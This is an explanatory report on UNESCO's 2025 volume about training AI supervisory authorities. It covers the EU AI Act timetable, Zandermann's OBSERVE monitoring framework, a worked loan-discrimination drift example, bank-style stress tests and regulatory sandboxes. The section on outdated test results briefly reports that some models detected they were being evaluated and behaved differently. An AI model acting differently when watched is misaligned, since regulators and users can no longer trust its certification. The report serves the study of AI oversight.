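# UNESCO's Report on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities

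## What the report is and the law it was written for

*Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* is a volume of eight papers on how public bodies can oversee artificial intelligence. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published it in November 2025. It is for the staff of supervisory authorities, the public bodies with legal power to check that AI systems follow the law and to act when they do not. This work is new in the European Union, where it comes from the AI Act, a law that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028.

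The claim that drew press attention is that checking an AI system once, before it goes into use, is not enough to keep it safe, and that authorities must become institutions that keep learning. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, makes the first point in the opening paper: "Certification at a single point in time cannot guarantee ongoing AI safety." On the second point, the press summary stays close to the wording of the volume's introduction.

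Zandermann starts by comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power. Regulators in those fields could rely on fixed standards because engineers can fully specify an aircraft or a reactor and trace cause and effect inside it. On Zandermann's account, an AI system's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in data and from feedback with its users, so it can shift after testing. What an output means also depends on where someone uses it. Zandermann supports the sentence about certification with a single paper, by Pavel Dolin and colleagues, on monitoring AI in digital health, although the claim covers AI of every kind.

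### Origin

The report came out of a project called "Supervising AI by Competent Authorities" ("competent authorities" is the AI Act's term for the national bodies that apply it). UNESCO, the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI, its Dutch initials) launched the project in The Hague on 5 October 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023), RDI's launch announcement, describes how the partners divided the work. UNESCO would survey existing practice, write case studies and train officials. RDI would put UNESCO in touch with authorities in other EU countries and comment on drafts. The Commission would provide support through its Technical Support Instrument, a programme that helps member states carry out reforms.

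According to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, a page on the project's results, UNESCO's support ran from December 2023 to December 2025. More than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended in-person training. Of the participants who gave feedback, 97% said the training met their needs. The Commission gives no figures on whether any authority supervised better afterwards. The project also produced three case studies, a map of the steps to compliance and a board game, and it contributed to GNAIS, a global network of supervisory authorities. RDI's *unesco publicaties*, a download page from 10 December 2025, lists the report with nine other documents, most of them more practical.

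The papers come from a one-day meeting of experts at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris on 28 May 2025. Sorbonne Université announced it as a forum for exchange among peers, with a few speakers briefly opening each session before a general discussion. The agenda, UNESCO's *Expert Roundtable Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), listed sessions on implementation models, sandboxes and other testing, innovation through supervision, and coordination across sectors. The volume's four parts have the same titles as these sessions. Six of the eight papers have an author among the listed speakers. The exceptions are the papers by Lorrayne Porciuncula, whose organisation sent a different speaker, and Carlos Moreira Antunes.

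The report is a collection of papers rather than a record of the meeting. Several speakers, including Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich, have no paper in it. The authors were still working months later, as Marc Rotenberg's footnotes cite sources consulted on 28 November 2025. UNESCO had announced a "comprehensive report" titled "Operationalising Pathways for AI Supervision" as the project's final product in its calendar entry for the event. The published collection is looser and has a different title. It covers only the first roundtable. Another followed on 30 September, and a participant from the Politecnico di Torino recounts that one of its panels dealt with impact assessment.

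The report is sometimes dated January 2026, but that date comes from press coverage. The news site Devdiscourse published an article about the report on 9 January 2026 and summarized its message as saying that one-time checks cannot govern AI.

### Authorship and standing

Each paper is the signed work of its authors, who come from research institutes, advocacy groups and public agencies.

| Authors | Organisation | Subject |
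|---|---|---|
| Kevin Zandermann | Tony Blair Institute | Continuous interpretation of how AI systems behave (the OBSERVE framework) |
| Fabio Seferi, Antonino Rotolo, Marco Billi | EUSAiR, a project on sandboxes | Regulatory sandboxes in the EU |
| Lucas Costa Dos Anjos | Brazil's data protection authority | Sandboxes as experiments by public bodies |
| Lorrayne Porciuncula | Datasphere Initiative | Sandboxes as a means of building trust |
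| Håkan Burden, Susanne Stenberg | RISE, a Swedish research institute | Building AI capacity through teamwork |
| Tereza Zoumpalova | The Future Society | Incident reporting and red lines |
| Carlos Moreira Antunes | Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre | Lessons from cybersecurity for coordination |
| Marc Rotenberg | Center for AI and Digital Policy | Cooperation among authorities |

On the imprint page, UNESCO states that the opinions are those of the authors and "do not commit the Organization". According to a second notice, the views do not reflect the official opinion of the European Union, which paid for the work. A headline that begins "UNESCO says" therefore attributes one think-tank researcher's words to an agency of 193 member states. UNESCO chose the experts and published the papers, which suggests that it finds the ideas worth an authority's time, but it has not adopted them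 as policy.

The press summary is also firmer than the text. The claim in the summary that one-time checks cannot govern AI goes further than Zandermann, who writes that certification cannot guarantee continuing safety. Certification could still catch many defects. When the editors present the paper, they restate Zandermann's position as supervision being "no longer about static compliance but about continuous interpretation". They are more careful in the general introduction, where they write that Zandermann's approach can help with complex, adaptive systems "when traditional audit methods fall short". The "shared conviction" they find across the papers is instead that supervision and innovation strengthen each other. They do call for institutions that "learn continuously", so that half of the summary is fair to the volume as a whole.

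The concluding remarks are milder still, and make a case for more training, more exchange and clearer procedures. The editors write that authorities are "gradually developing new capabilities" and starting to use a wider set of methods. They describe the approaches in the volume as reference points and say they do not wish to "prescribe uniform solutions". They do not mention certification.

### The EU AI Act in outline

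The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly, without a national law to put it into effect. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Its basic idea is to set duties according to the risk that a use of AI poses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices. Among them are social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.
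- **High risk.** These are systems in categories that the Act permits only under strict requirements, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers.
- **Limited risk.** Here the duties concern transparency, for instance the marking of AI-generated images and text.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems belong here, and the Act leaves them alone.

A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others can build many different products.

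A system can count as high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and biometric identification.

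Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. When a software firm sells a bank's personnel department a tool for ranking applicants, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach an adequate level of accuracy and security. Deployers have lighter duties, though some must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

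Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. This is the one-time check at issue in the press summary. For AI in Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which may involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can involve a notified body. Providers of other systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software, assess their own products. For a large share of high-risk AI, this self-assessment is as much a weakness as the fact that the check happens only once.

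The Act also applies after that check. Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing data on how a system performs after its release. Article 73 requires them to tell the authorities about serious incidents, meaning failures that cause certain grave harms. Zandermann ties part of the OBSERVE framework to both articles. The disagreement with the Act is about who does the monitoring, and is narrower than the press summary suggests. The law leaves routine monitoring to the provider, while authorities receive incident reports and can ask for documents or open an investigation. Zandermann wants high-risk systems to send operating data to the authority itself, either periodically or continuously.

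National market surveillance authorities police AI systems on the market. They can investigate, order corrections and have a system withdrawn. At EU level, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Its share of the work has grown since the UNESCO volume appeared. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office solely responsible for systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as most outside deployers.

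This matters because the report is mainly for national authorities. Suppose Dutch officials suspect that a chatbot sold by a model developer under its own name breaks the law. They can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to tell them whether it will act. If it does, it can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to give access to its systems and explain them, and impose penalties that accumulate daily.

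### The timetable in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both dates. The European Parliament voted for the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did so on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to start, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

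| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement starts for the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
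| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox in operation, a year later than first planned |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The first was the lack of harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that turn the Act's general requirements into concrete steps. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the rest. The second reason was that member states had been slow to set up their competent authorities, which the UNESCO project was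 training.

Opinions differ on how much the Omnibus changed. The National Law Review warns companies against reading it as a general pause, and as the table shows, the bans and the rules on general-purpose models already apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems too strict and objects that the legislators left them alone. The requirements did stay largely the same, but the shift of power to the AI Office is more than cosmetic.

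The Omnibus bears directly on the argument about one-time checks because it drops the requirement that the Commission issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission now only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. European Union legislators say this gives providers flexibility, but authorities will probably find it harder to compare plans that differ from firm to firm.

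Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin come under those duties only if their design later changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling units of the same model without any assessment. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. But a system's performance can worsen while its design stays the same. A credit-scoring model, for example, may do badly because the people who apply for loans have changed, a problem known as drift. The Act will not require the check before sale or the monitoring after it for privately used systems that were already on the market and whose design has not changed significantly.

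Because of the timetable, the Act's own monitoring system has hardly begun in practice. The legislators did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but those articles bind providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Zandermann's view that the monitoring system needs strengthening is therefore a prediction for now, as is the opposite view that it is adequate.

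### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

The volume's other foundation is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in November 2021. According to UNESCO's *Governing AI Nine Emerging Approaches for Lawmakers Worldwide* (2026), all 193 member states adopted it. The text sets out values and principles, such as respect for human rights, and gives policy guidance in eleven areas.

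UNESCO's recommendation on AI is not legally binding. UNESCO's constitution distinguishes recommendations from conventions, which are treaties that create legal obligations for the states that ratify them. A recommendation sets out principles and invites governments to act on them through their own laws. States are expected to submit it to their national authorities and report on what they have done, but they don't ratify it, and no court or fine enforces it. The lack of legal obligations probably helps explain how governments with very different views on AI could all agree to it.

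UNESCO therefore exerts its influence by giving advice. When the project launched in 2023, RDI reported that UNESCO was helping more than fifty countries apply the Recommendation by assessing how each governed AI and then drawing up a plan to fill the gaps. The report is also advisory. Authorities in the EU can act on it using powers that the AI Act gives them. Zandermann proposes that companies hand over operating data, but an authority outside the EU would first need a national law entitling it to ask for that data.

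## Supervision as continuous observation

Kevin Zandermann argues in the UNESCO volume that authorities need to interpret an AI system's behaviour as well as retest it in case that behaviour shifts. Interpretation takes people who know the law, the technology and the sector, and most of Zandermann's proposals are about how an authority can bring them together.

### Why a test result goes out of date

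Zandermann writes that AI systems "evolve continuously with new data and interactions". Some do, because their developers retrain them while they are in use. Many others keep the same parameters after release, though their performance can still drift.

Zandermann's sentence on certification draws on *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes three kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to outcomes does not, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In a label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the same inputs point to a different outcome, for instance after doctors adopt new guidelines. A lender could face all three in one recession if applicants became poorer, more borrowers defaulted,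 and once-safe jobs no longer predicted repayment.

According to Dolin and colleagues, clinicians mostly check for such changes manually and only occasionally. They tend to look at average performance, which can hide a failure in one group of patients. A review cited in the paper found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, had a plan for surveillance after release.

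Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of statistical tests instead. Whoever monitors the model first tests whether current data differ from the data before release. If they do, the next step is to test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, and then to look for the patients most affected. However, measuring performance requires the correct diagnoses, which often arrive late or not at all. The paper also leaves out generative models such as chatbots, so it supports Zandermann's claim only for medical systems that make predictions and, by extension, for similar ones such as credit-scoring models.

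*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for generative AI. Writing for NIST, the American standards agency, the researchers reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops. They give several reasons why tests before release fall short: developers mostly run them in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. A model that behaves differently under test is a more serious problem than drift, because its certificate could already be wrong when it is issued.

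Rao and colleagues also found that monitoring methods are immature. Workshop participants complained that there were no agreed standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." There is thus better evidence that systems need monitoring than that anyone knows how to do it well.

Zandermann proposes interpretative supervision, defined as "the institutional capacity to understand, contextualise, and act upon AI system behaviour". An authority's staff continuously judge what a system's behaviour means in its context of use, and use that judgement to make legally binding decisions. The idea comes from explainability research, but officials would need to understand a system's behaviour only well enough to say whether it was lawful, without having to decode the model's inner workings.

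### The seven parts of OBSERVE

OBSERVE is Zandermann's plan for building this capacity inside an authority. It has seven parts, one for each letter of the name, and the parts share information with one another.

| Part | What it takes in | What it produces | What it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory units | Test results, user complaints, monitoring data | Legal judgements about a system's behaviour | Enforcement, choice of systems to stress-test |
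| Behavioural monitoring | Operating data from high-risk systems | Alerts, with an account of their likely cause | Observatory units, risk assessments |
| Stakeholder networks | Knowledge from outside experts | Readings of what an output means in a given field | Observatory units, evidence libraries |
| Evidence libraries | Past failures, responses and their results | Patterns and precedents | Later judgements and responses |
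| Responsive frameworks | Alerts, incident reports, new research | Closer or lighter supervision, sandboxes, stress tests | Evidence libraries, new rules |
| Values integration | Ethical principles, impact assessments, public debate | Criteria for judging systems, ways to seek redress | The judgements of observatory units |
| Early warning systems | Research papers, patents, code, investment data | Scenarios and exercises | Stress tests, choice of new indicators |

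The plan centres on observatory units, which are specialist teams within an authority that monitor AI systems in use. Their members include technical experts, lawyers and people who know the sector. They translate technical anomalies, such as a fall in accuracy, into judgements that the authority can enforce. Zandermann gives the example of a transport regulator that finds clusters of near misses in data from self-driving cars and issues a safety directive before an accident happens.

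The units should have "direct escalation powers into enforcement". They could open an investigation, order a company to fix a system, or suspend it. Market surveillance authorities already have comparable powers under the AI Act, but the change would let analysts who spotted a problem act on it without first persuading another department. This would save time, but it would also let one team choose the indicator, interpret the result and impose the consequence. Zandermann does not say who would review a suspension or how strong the evidence for it must be.

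HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, uses "observatory" in a different sense, for independent institutions in which researchers, civil society groups, policymakers and affected communities monitor AI systems from outside. Such a body can also criticise the regulator, but it would normally have no power to demand data or stop a system.

Behavioural monitoring supplies the units with operating data, which high-risk systems would send through what Zandermann calls "regulatory telemetry pipelines". The authority would analyse the data with supervisory technology, software for collecting and examining data from the companies it supervises. Each indicator should correspond to a legal duty, so that a fairness measure, for example, reflects anti-discrimination law. Authorities should also be able to add indicators as new risks appear, without rewriting the rules. That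 would keep monitoring up to date, but providers would face demands for data they could not foresee when they designed the system.

Zandermann sorts the monitoring into four clusters:

- Fairness monitoring compares how a system's decisions fall on different groups, especially groups that the law protects.
- Robustness and reliability monitoring measures how far performance drops when the data or the surroundings change, or when someone attacks the system.
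- Manipulation and integrity monitoring looks for deception, misinformation and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads.
- Systemic and market risk monitoring looks for failures that hit many firms at once, disruption that spreads through critical infrastructure, and dominance by a few AI providers.

These clusters need very different data. A lender can count its own approvals, but it cannot see that five competitors rely on the same model and are starting to make the same mistake. To find systemic risk, an authority would have to combine reports from many companies. None of Zandermann's clusters clearly covers human factors, meaning how people and systems interact, so a bank employee who approves whatever the software recommends might not show up in any of the data. Rao and colleagues treat human factors as a separate category, and their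 workshop participants gave it a larger share of attention than the literature does.

The other parts of OBSERVE help the units interpret what they find and decide what to do. Stakeholder networks exist because no authority can employ specialists in every field that uses AI. An official may read a diagnostic score as a simple probability, while a clinician sees questions about patient safety and standards of treatment. Zandermann would give the experts public credit and access to anonymised cases in return for their help. Rotating appointments, term limits and declarations of interest would reduce the risk that companies capture the network.

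Evidence libraries record technical failures, how staff assessed them, what the authority did and whether it worked. Article 71 of the AI Act already provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, and Zandermann suggests expanding it to cover incidents and authorities' responses. Even without live data, such a record would let an authority facing its first discriminatory credit model look up what others had tried.

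Responsive frameworks would let authorities supervise a system more or less closely as the evidence about it changed. Standards would set an outcome, such as fair treatment, and leave companies some freedom in how to reach it. Authorities would have regulatory sandboxes for trying out new systems and stress tests for important ones already in use.

Values integration is the least developed part. Zandermann points to the principles of UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and calls for ethical impact assessments, public deliberation and ways for people to challenge decisions that affect them. The paper does not explain what an authority should do when values conflict. For example, treating two groups more equally might require a lender to make more loans that borrowers are unlikely to repay.

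Early warning systems deal with technology that has not yet reached the market. Analysts would scan research, patents, open-source code and investment for signs of new capabilities, then run exercises on how these might affect a critical sector. Zandermann also proposes legal protection for companies that voluntarily disclose risks. UNESCO, the OECD or the G7 could host an observatory to pool national authorities' findings.

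### An illustrative case: loan approvals

Zandermann suggests that a financial regulator's observatory unit might notice a drift in loan approvals and decide whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination. In a hypothetical case, a lender's AI model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 54% from group B at launch. Six months later, it still approves 60% of group A but only 43% of group B.

| | At launch | Six months later |
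|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group A | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate, group B | 54% | 43% |
| Ratio of B to A | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gap | 6 points | 17 points |
| Gap in standard errors, 1,000 applicants per group | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Gap in standard errors, 100 applicants per group | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The authority first has to consider whether chance could explain the gap. A standard error measures how much a figure typically varies from one sample of applicants to another. For the later gap of 17 percentage points, with 1,000 applicants per group, it is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 + 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.2 points, so the gap is about 7.7 standard errors. With 100 applicants per group, the standard error rises to about 7 points, and the same gap is only 2.4 standard errors. By a common convention, a result beyond about two standard errors is statistically significant, because chance alone would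 produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

Both results pass that mark, but the one from the smaller sample suggests only that a gap exists, not that it has grown. To test for growth, the authority must compare the later gap with the gap at launch, and both figures are uncertain. The increase of 11 points is about 3.5 standard errors with 1,000 applicants per group at each date, but only 1.1 with 100, so an official with the smaller sample could not conclude that the system had drifted since its conformity assessment.

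Repeated testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. An authority that ran the same test every month on fifty lenders with no problems should expect about thirty false alarms a year.

It could ask for stronger evidence by dividing the 5% risk equally among the twelve tests, which raises the threshold to about 2.9 standard errors. The gap in the large sample easily exceeds this, but the gap in the small sample no longer does. Dolin and colleagues recommend more flexible methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once. Even with these methods, a stricter test misses more real problems or finds them later. This would mostly harm customers of small lenders, which have the least data.

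Even when the gap is 7.7 standard errors, the authority knows only that chance is a poor explanation for it. In the larger sample, the gap was already 2.7 standard errors at launch, so if statistical significance settled the legal question, the authority would have had to object on the first day.

Lawyers must decide whether the law protects the characteristic that separates the groups, and which applicants to compare. The lender may not know who belongs to which group. If the groups differ in ethnic origin, EU data protection law restricts collecting that information. The applicants may also have changed, for instance if more people in group B now have heavy debts.

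Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The lender could argue that its model accurately measures applicants' ability to repay. The authority would then have to ask whether the model is equally accurate for both groups and whether another model could serve the same purpose with a smaller gap. Repayment records would help, but they take months or years to build up and do not exist for rejected applicants.

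If the authority finds a breach, it still has to choose a remedy. It might order the lender to correct the model or suspend it, and a suspension could delay loans for people in both groups. Zandermann is right that monitoring data need interpretation, since the authority cannot answer any of these questions from the ratio of 0.72 alone.

### The precedent of bank stress tests

Zandermann applies the idea of stress tests from finance to AI. In a bank stress test, a regulator describes a severe but plausible crisis, and the banks or the regulator estimate how it would affect the banks. Lyon (2026), in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, describes a scenario in which a breakdown in trade sends inflation soaring and British output plummeting. For AI, the crisis might be a large-scale corruption of training data or a failure that spreads from one model to the next.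 Authorities would select systems that are widely used, have critical effects on society or have triggered repeated alerts.

Zandermann cites the European Central Bank's stress tests as a mature model. The paper also credits the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, with pioneering tests of the whole financial system after the 2008 crisis. The paper's only source for this claim is a page on the Board's history. Outside finance, Zandermann mentions the cross-border exercises of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

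The precedent of bank stress tests supports repeated testing more than continuous observation, because each test takes place at a particular time and its result can go out of date. Bank regulators can also express many kinds of loss as a reduction in a bank's capital and compare what remains with a required minimum. AI has no equivalent measure, because nobody can add up unfairness, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack in a single unit.

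Testing systems one at a time would also miss some of the dangers Zandermann has in mind. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports official concern that AI agents used in trading could respond to a shock in similar ways and so make it worse, even though each agent might look sensible on its own. The Bank of England studies this kind of problem with a system-wide exercise, which follows a shock as it passes between firms. It is only now carrying out its second, on private markets. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise, but the Bank had not decided by October 2026.

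### Three stages and the limits Zandermann concedes

Zandermann does not expect every authority to build all of this at once. An authority with little capacity could appoint one person to lead its work on AI, keep a simple library of cases and join an international peer network. With more resources, it could set up a small observatory unit, adopt basic monitoring tools and convene expert groups. Only well-resourced authorities would introduce full real-time monitoring, make stress tests routine and lead international work on early warnings.

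This order is sensible, but it puts the remedy for outdated certificates last. At the lowest level, an authority would still learn about drift from complaints, incident reports and whatever the provider chose to disclose. Zandermann gives no costs, staff numbers or dates for any stage and reports no trial of the framework, so an authority cannot tell from the paper how much earlier it would catch a problem by moving up a level.

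The paper concedes that authorities may lack staff, data and access to proprietary systems, which would make their analysis shallower and their responses slower. It adds that developers know more about their products than supervisors do and may withhold technical details for commercial or strategic reasons. Zandermann therefore expects "sustained negotiation over access" and calls the framework a scaffold that authorities should adapt to local traditions and revise over time. The paper also accepts that collecting monitoring data is easier than telling a real signal from noise.

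Privacy is missing from these limits. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. They also describe a conflict between protecting users and seeing enough detail, since times and activities can help an outsider identify someone even when records omit names. An authority receiving continuous data from lenders, employers and hospitals would have to solve this problem on a large scale, and its records would attract thieves.

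### Live data in practice

There is no clear public example of an authority that receives a continuous stream of operating data from the AI systems it supervises, so this part of OBSERVE still appears to be a proposal. The editors of the UNESCO volume call supervisory technology "an emerging frontier" in their introduction to Zandermann's paper.

The AI Act does not require such a stream, because it leaves routine monitoring to providers. Zandermann, however, presents Article 72 as a function of the authorities. Data protection law, which is older and has an established enforcement system, relies on reports of particular events. For example, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) explains that a company must notify the authority of a data breach within 72 hours.

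Other researchers see the same gap. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act relies largely on company reports from before a product goes on sale. Providers must update their documents later, but they can generally use periodic reports that may tell authorities little about how an AI agent behaves in use. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which proposes a tool for continuous checks on language models, finds that nobody measures how a company's compliance in use differs from what it declared at release. These works analyse laws and methods and did not check every authority, so a live feed may exist in some country or sector.

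Finance is the obvious place to look for an example of continuous observation, because its regulators have long collected data from firms. Yet S&P Global reports that these regulators still struggle with basic data problems. It argues that automated tools could help them process and label large datasets in real time, but this is a forecast.

The closest working case is AI Live Testing, a programme of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for firms that are ready to use AI in financial markets. The FCA and a technical partner, Advai, help each firm with questions about evaluation, risk management and monitoring. The regulator learns how firms use AI and gets closer to real systems than it could by reading documents. But firms apply to take part, and the published description mentions no data feed to the regulator. Each firm's participation is also temporary; firms in the second group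 began testing in April 2026 and were due to finish by the end of the year (FCA, 2026).

British financial regulators do have working counterparts to some other parts of OBSERVE. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) partly serves as an evidence library, since it gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervisory work and from Live Testing. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a forum, launched in July, where financial firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. The forum resembles a stakeholder network, but its membership is narrower than Zandermann wants and it concentrates on cybersecurity.

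The Bank of England will also include advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that AI agents and openly available models have become more capable, and that recent incidents have shown how hard they are to control. In a survey reported by Business Quarter, 88% of responding financial firms expected the cybersecurity abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

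The 2027 exercise will examine how well financial institutions, and the sector as a whole, respond to an AI-related disruption and restore services such as payments. It covers the danger AI poses to banks but does not test their credit models, so a bank could do well in it while its own model treated applicants unfairly.

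## Regulatory sandboxes as a way for authorities to learn

An authority that receives no live data from companies can still study AI closely by working with a few developers before their products go on sale. It can do this in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited programme in which a company develops or tests a new system under the authority's supervision. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Three of the eight papers in the UNESCO volume discuss sandboxes, and all three present them as a way to train the authority as well as help the company. There is good evidence that sandboxes help companies, but very little on whether authorities learn from them.

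### What the AI Act allows

Under Article 3(55) of the AI Act, a competent authority sets up a regulatory sandbox where current or future providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, in real-world conditions if appropriate. The authority supervises the work, which has a time limit and follows a written sandbox plan.

Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, though several states can share one. The amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, also lets the AI Office open its own for the systems it supervises. Companies take part voluntarily. The authority advises them on what the Act requires, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the company's remedies work. Afterwards it writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons.

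The main legal relief is from fines. Authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows official guidance in good faith. The Act's wording grants this protection to "prospective providers", although existing providers can also take part. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), an overview by a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, assumes the protection covers both.

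| Matter | What a participant gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Fines under the AI Act | No fines if it follows the plan, terms and guidance | Protection if it departs from them |
| Fines under other laws | No fines if the responsible authority helped supervise and gave guidance | Protection if that authority took no part |
| Harm to other people | No relief | Freedom from liability for damage the tests cause |
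| Conformity assessment | An exit report that counts in its favour | A certificate, or an exemption from the assessment |
| Personal data | Permission to process it for some projects in the public interest | A general exemption from data protection law |
| Supervision | Advice from the authority | A right to continue: the authority can suspend or end the tests |

According to the Future of Life Institute, a company may use personal data in a sandbox only if the project needs them, and it must keep the data secure, share them with nobody outside and delete them after use.

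Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take an exit report "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. This should help a company whose product needs an outside assessor. A firm that sells recruitment software assesses its own product, so the exit report would matter mainly if an authority later investigated that product.

A sandbox under the Act ends before the product goes on sale. Officials examine the product for longer and more closely than in a conformity assessment, but their findings can go out of date in the same way. The lasting benefit for continuing supervision would have to be what officials learn and can use on other products.

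The European Commission's *Article 58* requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules to keep national sandboxes from diverging, covering who can take part, how companies apply and leave, and the terms for participants. Future of Life Institute's *Article 58* shows that the Digital Omnibus added governance to the list, including the role of data protection authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that the Commission's December 2025 draft gives small companies priority and free access but lets authorities recover costs from larger ones. The Commission had not adopted the rules by April 2026, and Marcelin noted that member states had to design their sandboxes and recruit staff without them.

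### EUSAiR's plan for running a sandbox

Fabio Seferi, Antonino Rotolo and Marco Billi wrote their UNESCO paper for EUSAiR, a two-year EU project that helps member states set up sandboxes. Their main idea is that an authority can leave much of the work to organisations the EU already funds. The more than 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs advise small companies and public bodies. Testing and Experimentation Facilities are large sites where developers can try out AI in realistic conditions. AI Factories offer computing power and technical help, and Data Spaces let organisations in one sector share data.

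The paper arranges a company's passage through the sandbox in seven steps:

1. **Pre-participation.** A hub assesses the company's readiness and helps it prepare.
2. **Application and selection.** The company applies and the authority reviews the application.
3. **Preparation.** They plan the work in detail and allocate resources.
4. **Participation.** The company develops and tests its system.
5. **Evaluation and exit.** They assess the results and draw conclusions.
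6. **Post-participation.** The company receives follow-up support.
7. **Reporting and monitoring.** Oversight and analysis continue.

Companies need different help at different stages, so the paper gives a minimum technology readiness level for each service. On this scale of 1 to 9, levels 1 and 2 cover ideas, levels 3 to 7 cover prototypes and their validation, and levels 8 and 9 cover the evaluation of systems in the settings where people will use them.

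| Minimum level | Services |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Guidance on whether the AI Act applies and how to comply; identifying risks; compliance with other laws |
| 3 | Development, training and testing; monitoring and acting on significant risks |
| 4 | Tools and benchmarks; measures to reduce risks; testing in real-world conditions |
| 5–6 | Preparation for conformity assessment |

The paper recommends applying these levels flexibly, because some companies need support earlier than others. The threshold for real-world testing is surprisingly low. A system at level 4 is still early in the prototype stage, but it could already affect real patients or job applicants. The paper does not specify what extra safeguards a test at this level would need.

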